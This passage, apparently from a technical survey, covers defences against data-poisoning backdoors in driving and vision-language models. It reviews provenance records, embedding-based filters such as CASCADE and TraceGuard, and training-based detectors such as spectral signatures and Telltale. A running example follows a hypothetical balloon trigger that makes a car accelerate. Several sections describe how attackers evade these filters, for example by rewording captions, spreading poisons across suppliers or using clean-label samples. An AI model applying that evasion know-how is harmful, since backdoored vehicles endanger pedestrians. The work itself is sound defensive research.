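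The most detailed official list comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). For each dataset, the group asks for a hash, the origin, the collection and labelling methods, the software involved and any dataset it derives from. Whoever compiles the list signs it. The scheme is voluntary, and the group warns that such a list is not enough by itself and needs to work with other security tools.

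These entries describe whole datasets, which is too coarse for a poisoning audit. With a single hash of a dataset file, an auditor can tell that something changed, but not which of a million clips. Using a Merkle root as the dataset hash would solve that problem if the developer kept each clip's hash. It would also protect confidential footage, since the list would contain only the root. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) also favours linking a list to its datasets cryptographically over including the raw data.

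An industry group at the European standards body ETSI published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* in 2021. A technical report with the same title followed in January 2025, according to a list of publications in Cadzow (2025). In the 2025 report, ETSI reviews how developers obtain training data and looks for gaps that future integrity standards might fill. The report can help an auditor see what is missing, but it doesn't set requirements for certifying a dataset.

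None of these documents measures how much poisoned data good records would help catch. The case for keeping such records rests mainly on the well-understood workings of hashes and signatures, and less on trials with poisoned data.

### Linking the declared data to the finished model

A bill of materials can list the hash of a dataset next to the hash of a model without proving that the model was trained on exactly that dataset. Someone with access to the training program could add 250 clips after the final check, and both hashes would still be correct.

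To close this gap, the developer can sign the dataset's Merkle root before training, then record the order of the samples, the random settings and the program version. The training program saves the model's weights at regular intervals. An auditor picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each using only the declared data, and compares the resulting weights with those saved at the end.

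How well this works depends on how much of the run the auditor repeats. Suppose the run has 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 10 at random. If the undeclared clips affected 200 intervals, the auditor has about an 89% chance of picking at least one of them. If they affected only one, the chance is 1%. Processors also round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches, and a careful attacker might keep their changes small enough to be accepted too.

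Repeating parts of a large training run is expensive and requires access to the data and weights. A short fine-tuning run is more practical to check because the auditor may be able to repeat all of it. Neither check covers the earlier training of a downloaded base model unless its supplier kept the same records.

The developer could also train the model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer isolated from the rest of the machine. The NSA and its partners recommend enclaves for processing data. An enclave could sign a statement linking the dataset's root to the finished weights, though the auditor would then have to trust the hardware. All of these methods show only which data the developer used, so a model would pass even if the declared data were poisoned.

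### Using the records to narrow the search

Provenance records can make a weak detector much more useful. The detector in the earlier example found 200 of the 250 balloon clips, but it also flagged 1% of the clean clips, so only 2% of its flags were correct.

Suppose all 250 poisoned clips came from one vendor that supplied 20,000 of the million. The detector would flag about 400 of that vendor's clips, 200 of them poisoned and about 200 clean. A clean vendor of the same size would have about 200 flags, give or take 14, so the difference is far too large to be chance.

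The auditor can make the same comparison between vehicles, annotators, upload dates and versions of the labelling model. Comparing combinations of these also helps. For example, clips from 40 different cars may appear unrelated until the auditor finds in the records that one account uploaded them all within two days.

A high count is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack. A vendor that records mostly at night may get more flags because night scenes are unusual, so the auditor should compare its clips with other night recordings. Among thousands of sources, some will also stand out by chance. An attacker who knows about the comparison can avoid detection by spreading the poisoned clips across vendors. If 200 vendors supplied 5,000 clips each and 250 poisoned clips were spread evenly among them, each vendor would have about one extra flag on top of the usual 50, too few to stand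 out.

Reviewers can also use the records to decide which clips to inspect. Clips with no original hash, no named annotator or a gap in their history deserve more attention. Suppose reviewers have time to open 2,000 of the million clips. If they choose at random, they have about a 39% chance of opening at least one of the 250 poisoned clips. If all 250 are among 20,000 poorly documented clips and the reviewers choose 1,000 of their 2,000 from that group, they are almost certain to open at least one.

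If the poisoned clips are all in the well-documented part of the dataset, that choice leaves only about a 22% chance that the remaining 1,000 inspections will reach one. An attacker with access to a trusted supplier would benefit from this, so reviewers should keep inspecting well-documented sources. Reviewers could also open a poisoned clip and miss it, because a clean-label balloon clip would look like an ordinary drive down an empty road.

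## Screening image-text data before training

A poisoned clip can have a complete and genuine history, so the auditor also has to examine its contents. Much of the data for vision-language driving models pairs an image with text, such as a street scene with a caption or with a question and its answer. Before training, an auditor can run these pairs through a public encoder, a network that turns images or text into embeddings, and look for pairs that don't fit. The encoder's weights aren't updated during screening. Other detectors need a training run first because they look for signs of poison in a model trained on the suspect data.

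The main published tests of these screens used general photographs, product pictures and medical scans, so the screens' error rates may differ on driving data.

### Comparing an image with its text

Most of these screens use CLIP, a pair of encoders that learned from 400 million images with accompanying text. One encoder handles images and the other handles text, and training gave matching images and texts similar embeddings. For an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

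$$\kappa(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A similarity filter scores how well each caption matches its image and discards the pairs with the lowest scores. Curators of web datasets already do this to remove captions that don't describe their images, so an auditor can try it with little effort.

The filter is best suited to attacks that swap the caption. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who adds a trigger to a picture of a deer and changes the caption to say it shows a cat. They tested nine backdoor attacks on CC3M, a set of about 3.3 million captioned web images, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. In seven of the attacks, the image and caption of a randomly chosen poisoned pair matched worse than those of a randomly chosen clean pair more than 99% of the time. But a few poisoned pairs scored as well as ordinary ones, so to catch every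 poisoned pair, the filter also had to flag 46% of the clean pairs on average.

Similarity filters are even less effective when the poisoned caption plausibly fits its image. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, used ordinary words as triggers. In their shopping example, any search containing "T-shirt" brings up the attacker's product. They altered 116 of 28,225 training samples in the image-search dataset CIRR, and the attacker's image then came first in 98.6% of searches containing the trigger word. In another version, which used fashion pictures, the target image suited the trigger word. The similarity scores of clean and poisoned pairs largely overlapped, so no threshold could separate them well.

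In a car, a passenger or the navigation software might supply such a word without the attacker's help. The attack is limited in practice because the 98.6% result required altering every training sample that contained the word. When Zhang and colleagues altered only 70 of the 116 samples, the attacker's image came first in 44% of searches.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran several filters, including the similarity filter, on 19 attack configurations from the research literature. The similarity filter found 9% of the text-guided poisons. It found none in two attacks, Shadowcast and MP-Nav, which teach a model to confuse one concept with another through image-text pairs that look reasonable. A clean-label balloon clip would pose the same difficulty, since the text "accelerate" suits a picture of an empty road.

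### Looking for isolated samples

A density method measures how closely other embeddings surround a sample's embedding. If a clip's ten nearest neighbours are 0.6 away on average, while those neighbours are about 0.3 from their own nearest neighbours, the ratio of 2 suggests that the clip is isolated and worth inspecting.

Huang and colleagues published a method of this kind for CLIP training data at ICLR 2025. Two teams later tested it and got very different results. Chen and colleagues found that it could catch every poisoned pair while flagging an average of 7.9% of clean ones. When Li and colleagues tested it, it caught 7.4% of the poisoned samples on average and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones.

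The teams used different datasets, thresholds and mostly different attacks, which may explain part of the gap. The encoder may explain more of it, because a density score depends entirely on where the encoder places each sample. Some of the favourable figures are also inconsistent. For one attack, Chen and colleagues report that the method caught every poisoned pair at a false-positive rate of 2.1%. That would require a poisoned pair to rank as more suspicious than a clean one at least 97.9% of the time, but they report 95.3%. The figures for a second attack have the same problem.

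Density methods may also miss some attacks, because poisoned samples that resemble one another can be neighbours and so not look isolated. Li and colleagues tested a simple density score on five attacks, and it found at most 7% of the poisoned samples when they allowed it to flag 5% of clean ones.

### Asking a second model

An auditor can also use another vision-language model to check each image-text pair. Zhu and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with the Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC). The second model answers questions about the image, and the software looks for contradictions between those answers and the text in the dataset. If the model detects a child near the kerb but the paired text is "the road is clear, accelerate", the pair is suspicious.

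In tests by Li and colleagues, VDC found 98% of the poisons in an attack that put a small patch on images and swapped their captions. It found 14% of the Shadowcast poisons and none of the MP-Nav poisons, whose text conflicted little with their images. It found 75% of the poisons in the text-guided attack but also flagged 66% of the clean samples, so it did little better than flagging samples at random.

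VDC's false-positive rate varied from 8% to 66% across the 19 attacks. An auditor using VDC would need to know how often the second model disagrees with correct text in the dataset being audited. Such disagreements may be common for driving answers, because two competent drivers can describe the same scene differently or choose different manoeuvres.

### A statistical test for doubtful pairs

Chen and colleagues developed their own method, CASCADE, which classifies the clear cases first and then applies a statistical test to the rest. In the first stage, a captioning network predicts the embedding of a suitable caption from the image alone. The software then scores how well the image matches the predicted caption and the real one, and compares the two scores. For example, if the predicted caption scores 0.30, a real caption that scores 0.28 looks clean because the difference is only 0.02,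 while one that scores 0.12 looks suspicious because the difference is 0.18.

The software accepts pairs that clearly belong to the group with small differences. It treats the 100 pairs with the largest differences as presumed poisons and leaves the rest undecided.

The second stage looks only at the text. In the attacks that CASCADE targets, poisoned captions tend to resemble one another because they all describe the attacker's target. The software gives each undecided caption a score for its distance from the 100 presumed poisons. It also scores each of the 100 by its distance from the other 99. If $m$ of the presumed poisons score at least as high as the undecided caption, the caption's p-value is

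$$p=\frac{1+m}{101}$$

If $m$ is 3, $p$ is about 0.04. The caption is further out than almost all the presumed poisons, so a test at the 5% level accepts it as clean. If $m$ is 40, $p$ is about 0.41, and the software flags the pair.

This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that at the 5% level the test wrongly accepts a poisoned pair no more than 5% of the time, provided that the pair and the presumed poisons are like random draws from the same population. That condition holds only roughly here, because the software chose the most blatant pairs as its reference. Chen and colleagues call the condition idealised and support it by checking the reference set. In eight attacks, 92% to 98% of the presumed poisons were real. The guarantee doesn't cover poisons that the first stage has already accepted, and an auditor who quotes the 5% figure in a report should say so.

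Across the nine attacks, CASCADE could catch every poisoned pair at an average false-positive rate of 5.8%. The rate was 11.5% for a clean-label attack and 15.4% for BadCLIP, which optimises its visual trigger. Chen and colleagues knew which pairs they had poisoned, so they could work out the threshold that caught every one. An auditor wouldn't know this and would probably get a worse result.

Training on the filtered data cut the average attack success rate from 80% to 0.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 58.2%, compared with 59.7% for a model trained on clean data. Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method, optimised the trigger to suit the target and varied the captions. Against these attackers, the false-positive rate at full recall rose to as much as 11.4%, and up to 11% of attacks succeeded after filtering.

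CASCADE always selects 100 presumed poisons, even if the dataset contains none, and Chen and colleagues report no test on clean data. They say the method can't immediately handle training data that keeps growing, which matters for driving because fleets upload new clips all the time. They also say it may need retraining for several languages, which matters because one of the driving backdoors already described uses Chinese questions in an English dataset.

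### Comparing each sample with its neighbours

Li and colleagues designed their filter, TraceGuard, around the fact that a few hundred poisoned samples can change a model trained on a much larger dataset only if they push it in the same direction. Each sample may look normal by itself, but they should have something in common. Two samples reinforce each other during training when the model represents them similarly and both push its output the same way.

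TraceGuard can't measure that push directly, because nobody has trained the model yet. It looks for indirect signs in the embeddings from a fixed CLIP model. The first sign is neighbour support, which measures whether samples with similar images also have similar text:

$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_x^k(i)} e_y(y_i)\cdot e_y(y_j)$$

$y_i$ is the text of sample $i$, $N_x^k(i)$ is the set of $k$ samples whose images are most similar to the image of sample $i$, and $e_y$ gives a text's embedding, scaled to length 1. The formula averages the similarity between the sample's text and its neighbours' texts. Li and colleagues used ten neighbours, but three are enough for an example with invented numbers.

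For example, a balloon clip might show a child near the kerb but carry the text "accelerate". Its three nearest images show similar streets, and their texts advise slowing down. If the text similarities are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, the clip's neighbour support is 0.30. A clean clip from the same street might have similarities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and so a support of 0.80. The balloon clip's low support marks it as suspicious.

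If two of the three neighbours are other balloon clips with the same false text, the similarities might be 1.00, 1.00 and 0.30. The support then rises to 0.77, almost as high as for the clean clip. Something like this happened with MP-Nav, which concentrates its poisons among similar images. Its typical poisoned sample had more support in this direction than a typical clean one. A clean-label balloon clip on an empty road could also have high support, because its neighbours would be other empty-road clips with "accelerate" in their text.

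TraceGuard therefore calculates five more features:

- Neighbour support in the other direction, which finds samples with similar text and compares their images.
- Neighbour disagreement. The software moves from a sample to its image neighbours and on to their text neighbours, then repeats the two steps in the opposite order. A large value means that the two routes lead to different samples.
- The support gap, which is large when a sample is close to its neighbours in one form, image or text, but not in the other.
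- Phrase frequency, the share of the dataset that contains the sample's most common phrase.
- Erasure gain. The software deletes one phrase at a time and records the largest resulting rise in neighbour support. A large rise suggests that a single phrase causes the mismatch.

Li and colleagues tested whether these features track attack strength by making weak, intermediate and full-strength versions of five attacks at the same poisoning rate. The poisoned samples stood out more as the attacks got stronger, but no single feature worked for all five attacks. At a 5% false positive rate, neighbour disagreement found 90% of the Shadowcast poisons, and phrase frequency found all of the text-guided ones. The best feature for BadCLIP found only 28% of its poisons.

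### Deciding what to remove

TraceGuard converts the features to ranks because they have different scales. It then combines these ranks into five rankings and counts how many place each sample in the top 10%. Agreement between rankings is stronger evidence of poisoning than one extreme value, because rare but clean samples can rank highly on a single feature.

The software then picks the ranking whose top samples have the highest counts in general and decides how far down to cut. For each candidate share $p$ of the dataset, from 1% to 70%, it calculates the contrast $c$, the average count within the top share minus the average count in the rest. It chooses the share that maximises

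$$p\,(c-2)$$

among those with a contrast of at least 1. Suppose the contrast is 3.5 for the top 1%, 3.0 for the top 5% and 2.2 for the top 10%. The results are 0.015, 0.050 and 0.020, so the software provisionally selects the top 5%. If no share has enough contrast, it selects the top 1% anyway.

The software then tries to improve the selection. If the selected samples share phrases that are uncommon in the rest of the dataset, it gathers every sample with those phrases, including samples below the cut. If they don't, it looks for a sharp drop in the feature values near the top of a ranking and keeps only the samples above the drop. It then removes the improved set with the highest contrast from the dataset, or the original selection if no improved set qualifies.

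On MP-Nav, this last step raised recall from 5% to 100% and cut the false-positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

### Results on 19 attacks

The table gives Li and colleagues' results for the four filters. The first two columns are averages over all 19 attacks. The other columns give recall for the patch attack with swapped captions, the text-guided attack, and Shadowcast.

| Filter | Mean recall | Mean false-positive rate | Patch attack | Text-guided attack | Shadowcast |
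|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text similarity | 36.5% | 4.6% | 97.4% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Density (Huang and colleagues) | 7.4% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% | 98.4% | 74.7% | 14.0% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

TraceGuard found at least 90% of the poisons in every attack. After training on the filtered data, the attack success measure was 1% or lower in 13 of the 19 cases. On BadCLIP++, a stealthier successor to BadCLIP, TraceGuard reduced the attack success rate to 4%, while removing the same number of samples at random left it at 89%.

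Some of the attacks rarely succeeded even without a filter. Guo and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for their clean-label attack, but in this reproduction it succeeded only 4.4% of the time without filtering and 6.8% after filtering. TraceGuard found 90% of the attack's poisons, but that is weak evidence of how well it would detect a working version.

Filtering also made some models worse at ordinary tasks. Performance fell by 19 points on Shadowcast and 14 on MP-Nav. Li and colleagues found similar losses when they removed only the detected poisons and kept every clean sample, so false positives were not the main cause. The models had apparently also learned something useful from the poisoned samples.

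### Where TraceGuard failed

TraceGuard found 91% of the poisons from ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons text, yet the attack's success rate went from 93% to 94%. In a separate trial, Li and colleagues removed only the poisons that TraceGuard had found, and the remaining 9% were enough to keep the backdoor working 79% of the time. Removing every poison reduced the success rate to less than 2%.

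An auditor can't assume a dataset is safe just because a filter has removed most of the poisoned clips. At 91% recall, about 22 of the 250 balloon clips would remain, and nobody knows whether 22 would be enough to plant the backdoor. The auditor can still look for a feature the detected clips share, search the whole dataset for it, and ask testers to try it on the retrained model.

The second failure concerns the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues resampled the BadCLIP++ data to vary the amount of poison. TraceGuard missed every poisoned sample at all four tested rates between zero and 5%, although it removed 10% of each dataset. It found them all at 20%. The misses at low rates are hard to reconcile with the main test, in which TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poisons at a rate that works out at about 0.3%. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

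Recall at low poisoning rates matters most to an auditor, since an attacker who contributes a few hundred clips to a large dataset will poison far less than 5% of it. The conflicting results suggest that recall depends on details of the dataset as well as on the attack. A higher poisoning rate doesn't always improve recall either. For another attack, recall fell from 100% to 3% when the rate rose from 10% to 20%. Before relying on TraceGuard, an auditor should hide known, harmless test poisons in a copy of the developer's data at several low rates and measure how many TraceGuard finds.

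Attackers can also adapt. When Li and colleagues reworded the text-guided poisons using two alternative phrasings, recall fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. The rewording did not weaken the attack on average, though results varied widely between training runs. Varying the text did not change recall on BadCLIP++ or MP-Nav. Changing both images and text cut recall on BadCLIP++ to 1% in two of three variants, but those two variants succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a filter.

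The assumption behind TraceGuard, that evading it weakens the attack, therefore holds only in some cases. In others, the attacker only needs to find another way to say the same thing. The method is public, so the auditor has to assume that a capable attacker has read it. Adding a different kind of check would force the attacker to evade both.

In the fourth failure, TraceGuard removed between 5% and 10% of the samples from three clean datasets, and 20% from a mixture of four clean sources. It always selects some samples, so it can't report that a dataset is clean. An auditor therefore can't infer an attack just because the filter removed something. At the 5.4% average rate, it would flag about 54,000 of a million clean samples.

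The mixture also creates a problem for auditors who compare flags between vendors. All four sources were the same size and equally clean, but TraceGuard removed 41% of one and 6% of another. Li and colleagues warn against treating a removal as proof that the contributor meant harm. Automatic deletion could also remove rare scenes that the car needs to learn from, so setting flagged clips aside for inspection is safer.

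TraceGuard also depends heavily on the choice of encoder. The 98.4% average came from one version of CLIP. When Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests with four other encoders and otherwise the same settings, average recall over the 19 attacks was about 72%, 67%, 63% and 28%. On MP-Nav, three of the four detected no poisoned samples, and the other detected all of them but also flagged 53% of the clean samples. The settings may suit the original encoder or the particular datasets, and an auditor working with new data cannot know in advance which encoder will do best.

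Several attacks in one dataset can make each other harder to detect, so finding one is no reason to stop searching. When Li and colleagues mixed poisons from BadCLIP++ and the patch attack, TraceGuard found all of the BadCLIP++ poisons but only 5% of the patch poisons. When the mixture included two more attacks, it found the patch poisons but missed nearly all of the BadCLIP++ ones.

### Larger datasets and driving clips

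The largest dataset in the TraceGuard tests had 591,753 samples. The timed steps took three to four hours on a machine with powerful graphics processors, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of samples. At that pace, a million samples would take about six hours, which is practical. It is less clear whether recall would stay as high, because the poisoning rate in the balloon example is only about a twelfth of the rate in the main BadCLIP++ test.

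The method would also need changes for driving clips. Consecutive video frames look almost identical, so the ten nearest neighbours of a poisoned frame could all come from the same clip and have the same false text, which would give the frame high neighbour support. The auditor can avoid this by comparing each frame only with frames from other drives.

The text is harder to screen because phrases such as "accelerate" and "keep lane" probably appear in a large share of clean driving samples, so a search for phrases that are common in suspect samples and rare elsewhere may find nothing. Some driving models also learn from paths, which are lists of coordinates. CLIP was trained on images and their accompanying text, so there is little reason to expect it to recognise that a list of coordinates would take the car into a pedestrian.

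## Finding poison by training a model on the data

Screens such as TraceGuard can only estimate what a model would learn from the suspect data. Other detectors train a trial model on the data, including any poison, and examine how it processes each sample. This model is used only for inspection, never in a car. It may process a poisoned clip differently from a clean one even when both have the same label. For example, it might output "accelerate" for most clips because the road is empty, but for the balloon clips because the balloon is there.

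This method works only if the trial model learns the backdoor. If the model is too small or trains too briefly to pick up the trigger, the poisoned clips may go undetected, and a larger production model could still learn the backdoor from them.

### Activation clustering

The two earliest methods date from 2018, and researchers now use them mainly as baselines and building blocks. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the suspect data and recorded the output of its last hidden layer for each sample as that sample's embedding. For each class, they compressed every embedding to ten numbers and split the samples into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

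K-means always produces two groups, even from a clean class, so the auditor still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The relative sizes of the groups give a first clue, because clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A more reliable check was to retrain without the suspicious group and then use the new model to classify it. A model trained without the mislabelled balloon clips would mostly classify them as "slow down", which would expose the false labels. Clean-label balloon clips could pass this check, because their labels are sensible.

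One test used traffic signs cut from video recorded by a moving car. The researchers added an image of a sticky note to stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The method separated the poisoned signs from clean ones perfectly when the poisoned signs made up 15% or 33% of the speed limit class. At 10% or less, the researchers could not plant the backdoor.

A later paper, *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2024), reports that the method fails when less than 10% of the attacked class is poisoned, because k-means is bad at separating groups of very unequal size. If 100,000 of the million clips in the balloon example had the label "accelerate", the 250 poisoned clips would make up only 0.25% of that class. The method also fails when more than half the class is poisoned, because it then mistakes the clean samples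 for the poison.

The silhouette score, another way to judge the two groups, measures how cleanly they separate. In the 2018 tests, a poisoned class of warning signs scored 0.09, the same as its clean version. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports overlapping scores, with some clean sets scoring higher than sets with backdoor samples. Those samples exploited weaknesses in normally trained models, so the result is only indirect evidence about planted poison.

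### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each sample a score instead of splitting the class in two. They reasoned that a network amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone can predict the attacker's label. The poisoned samples should therefore lie to one side of the class in the trained network's embeddings, even if they look ordinary as raw images.

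For each class, the software subtracts the average embedding $\hat R$ from every embedding $R(x_i)$. It then finds the direction $v$ in which the centred embeddings spread out most, known as the top singular vector, and calculates each sample's score:

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The following example uses invented embeddings of just two numbers for eight clips labelled "accelerate". Their average is (1, 3).

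| Clip | Embedding | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 1) | (−1, −2) | 4 |
| Clean | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | 4 |
| Clean | (0, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (1, 0) | (0, −3) | 9 |
| Clean | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Poisoned | (1, 7) | (0, 4) | 16 |
| Poisoned | (1, 8) | (0, 5) | 25 |

The centred points vary far more in the second number than in the first, so $v$ is (0, 1) and each point's score is the square of its second number. The two poisoned clips score highest.

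The auditor must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and the software removes one and a half times that many from each class, even a class with no poison. With a limit of two, it removes the three clips that score 25, 16 and 9, one of which is clean. With ten classes and a limit of 250, it would remove 3,750 samples, at most 250 of them poisoned.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They usually added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. After they removed the flagged images and retrained the network, the trigger worked little more often than it would on a clean network. More poisoned images were left behind when the network had learned the trigger less well. With 250 poisoned images, at most five remained whenever the attack had succeeded more than 95% of the time, but 57 remained in a test where it had succeeded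 only 74% of the time.

The researchers also proved that the method separates the two groups almost completely if their averages are far enough apart:

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average embeddings of the clean and poisoned samples, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the standard deviation within either group in any direction. The averages must be about $11\sigma$ apart at 5% poison, and about $49\sigma$ apart at the 0.25% of the balloon example. The method can work when this condition isn't met, but the guarantee becomes much harder to obtain as the poisoned share shrinks.

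SPECTRE (2021) strengthens the signal by using some samples known to be clean, but it still needs an estimate of the poisoning rate, according to *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes an attack that evades activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. The attacker adds samples that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, which makes the poisoned embeddings look more like clean ones.

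Spectral signatures are still used. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models that process program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

### Classes and clusters in driving data

Both 2018 methods check the data one class at a time, because a poisoned sample stands out only against others with the same label. Traffic signs have such classes, but paths made of coordinates and written answers do not. An auditor could sort driving clips into groups such as "brake", "turn left" and "accelerate", but the result would depend on how the auditor set the boundaries between groups.

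Both methods also depend on the poisoned samples forming a visible group. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), an earlier survey by Guo, Tondi and Barni, notes that subtle triggers can leave poisoned and clean embeddings poorly separated, as in an attack on CIFAR-10 that changes a single pixel. However, Tran and colleagues removed most of the poisoned samples in similar attacks, so the outcome probably depends on the details of the attack and the network.

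Clean driving data forms groups too. The "accelerate" class covers motorway entries, green lights and empty country roads, and near-identical frames from one drive will also cluster. Tran and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by merging cats and dogs into one class, and their method still worked. Activation clustering also worked on a varied class of warning signs. A fleet's recordings are far more varied than the data in either test.

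### Testing what a cluster does to the model

Guo, Tondi and Barni designed CCA-UD for classes that contain several natural groups. It uses DBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance. CCA-UD then tests whether each group contains something that can change the model's answer.

Suppose DBSCAN finds a cluster of balloon clips under "accelerate". The software averages their embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of known clean "accelerate" clips. The difference should mostly represent the balloon. The software then adds this difference to the embeddings of clean clips from other classes, such as "brake". If the share of these clips whose predicted class changes to "accelerate" reaches a set threshold, the software marks the whole cluster as poisoned. In tests on small photographs and on faces, the threshold was only 2% and 5% respectively.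 An ordinary cluster should differ less from the clean average, and adding its difference should change hardly any predictions.

In a test on German traffic signs with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, CCA-UD found 96.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the clean images in the attacked classes. It scored 0.993 for ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.897 for activation clustering. It also found every poisoned image in a clean-label attack on clothing images, with a false-positive rate of 5.3%.

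However, a harmless cluster in a driving dataset could fail the test, and the software could mark it as poisoned. Clips of lights turning green may form a cluster under "accelerate", and adding their features to a scene at a red light may well change the answer to "accelerate" even though the model is behaving correctly. Guo, Tondi and Barni tested only image classifiers and left other kinds of model to future work.

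### ASSET and confusion training

Two methods from 2023 use the training itself to push clean and poisoned samples apart. Both need a set of clean samples.

ASSET first trains a model to have a low loss, or measure of error, on the clean set. It then trains the model to raise its loss on the whole suspect dataset. The two steps largely cancel out for clean samples, which resemble the clean set, but not for poisoned ones, which end up with a high loss. The tests in *ASSET* (2023) include seven attacks on image classifiers, with poisoning rates from 0.05% to 10%.

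Confusion training gives the clean samples random labels and mixes them with the suspect data. The random labels stop the model from learning the ordinary task, but it can still learn the link between trigger and label because that link stays consistent. If the model still predicts the label a sample came with, the sample may be poisoned. On the balloon clips, for example, the model could no longer recognise an empty road but might still output "accelerate" whenever it detected a balloon.

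### Reading each sample's loss over time

Gao and colleagues designed their detector, Telltale, to need no clean samples, no estimate of the poisoning rate and no classes. It records each sample's loss after every epoch, which is one full pass through the training data. They argue that a model learns the ordinary task and the backdoor as separate tasks, so the losses of clean and poisoned samples follow different curves.

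A simple rule such as "flag the samples with the lowest loss" doesn't work. In their tests, the poisoned samples had a lower loss than the clean ones when the trigger was a white square, but a higher loss in a clean-label attack called Narcissus. Telltale therefore compares the shapes of the curves in four steps:

1. It discards the early epochs and keeps the part after the model has stopped improving much. In a run of 120 epochs, this was roughly the last 30.
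2. A small neural network compresses each curve to reduce random noise.
3. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into slow and fast waves, converts the compressed curve into the strengths and timings of those waves.
4. DBSCAN looks for samples that lie apart from the main group.

A made-up example shows why the third step might help. Over four epochs, one clip's loss stays at 0.2 while another's alternates between 0.3 and 0.1. Both average 0.2, but in a Fourier transform of the four values, the component that measures alternation is 0 for the first clip and 0.4 for the second.

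Telltale transforms the compressed curve, though, so the resulting numbers may no longer correspond to successive epochs. The transform is reversible, so it adds no information, but when Gao and colleagues left it out, recall fell to 83% and the false-positive rate rose to 40%. They don't say whether they readjusted DBSCAN's distance setting for that trial, so a poorly fitting setting may explain part of the decline in performance.

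### Telltale's reported results

In their summary, Gao and colleagues claim a detection accuracy (by which they mean recall) of at least 95.52% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.61% across all their tests. Several of their own results miss those limits by less than one percentage point. Recall was 94.65% on recordings of spoken digits and 95.44% on a set of written questions. The false-positive rate was 0.75% on a large image collection and 1.24% on a clean copy of CIFAR-10, about twice the claimed maximum.

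The table shows how Telltale compared with the two 2023 methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Test | ASSET | Confusion training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, a clean-label attack | 90.72%, 1.46% | 12.00%, 8.31% | 95.52%, 0.61% |
| Backdoor that works on only one class | 73.38%, 37.52% | 96.80%, 2.35% | 97.55%, 0.45% |
| Attack designed to make embeddings blend in | 65.34%, 24.61% | 93.45%, 4.90% | 95.33%, 1.97% |
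| Clean dataset | No poison, 37.02% | No poison, 6.59% | No poison, 1.24% |

Gao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test could be less favourable to Telltale. The Narcissus result also rests on only 25 poisoned images (0.05% of 50,000), so missing one more would lower recall by four percentage points.

The second row matters for driving because an attacker might want the balloon to trigger the backdoor only when a child is near the kerb. The attacker limits the backdoor this way by also adding correctly labelled balloon clips from other scenes.

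Gao and colleagues claim that Telltale works on regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. This could matter even more, since a driving path consists of numbers, but the claim rests on one experiment. They took a training set of 4,113 face photographs, added a white square to 1% of them (about 41), and changed the age label on each of those to 50. Telltale found all the poisoned photographs and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the clean ones. Every poisoned photograph had the same false age, but in a real attack on path data, the false paths could vary with the scene, or the attacker could use a clean-label clip, whose path is the one the car really took.

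Telltale seems to be least accurate on difficult clean samples. In two of the tests, the model also misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged. Fleet software selects scenes where the current model's predictions are uncertain, so a driving dataset may contain many difficult samples, which are some of the most useful for training.

Even at the favourable figures of 95.52% recall and a 0.61% false-positive rate, Telltale would find about 239 of the 250 balloon clips and flag about 6,100 clean ones, leaving a lot of clips to check. The poisoning rate in that example is also half the lowest rate tested.

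Telltale also needs many training epochs. The CIFAR-10 models trained for at least 120, and the shortest run, which fine-tuned an existing image classifier, took 30. Developers often fine-tune large vision-language models for only a few epochs, which would leave almost no curve to analyse. An auditor could train a smaller model for longer, but this would work only if the smaller model learned the same backdoor.

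### Fine-tuning sets for vision-language models

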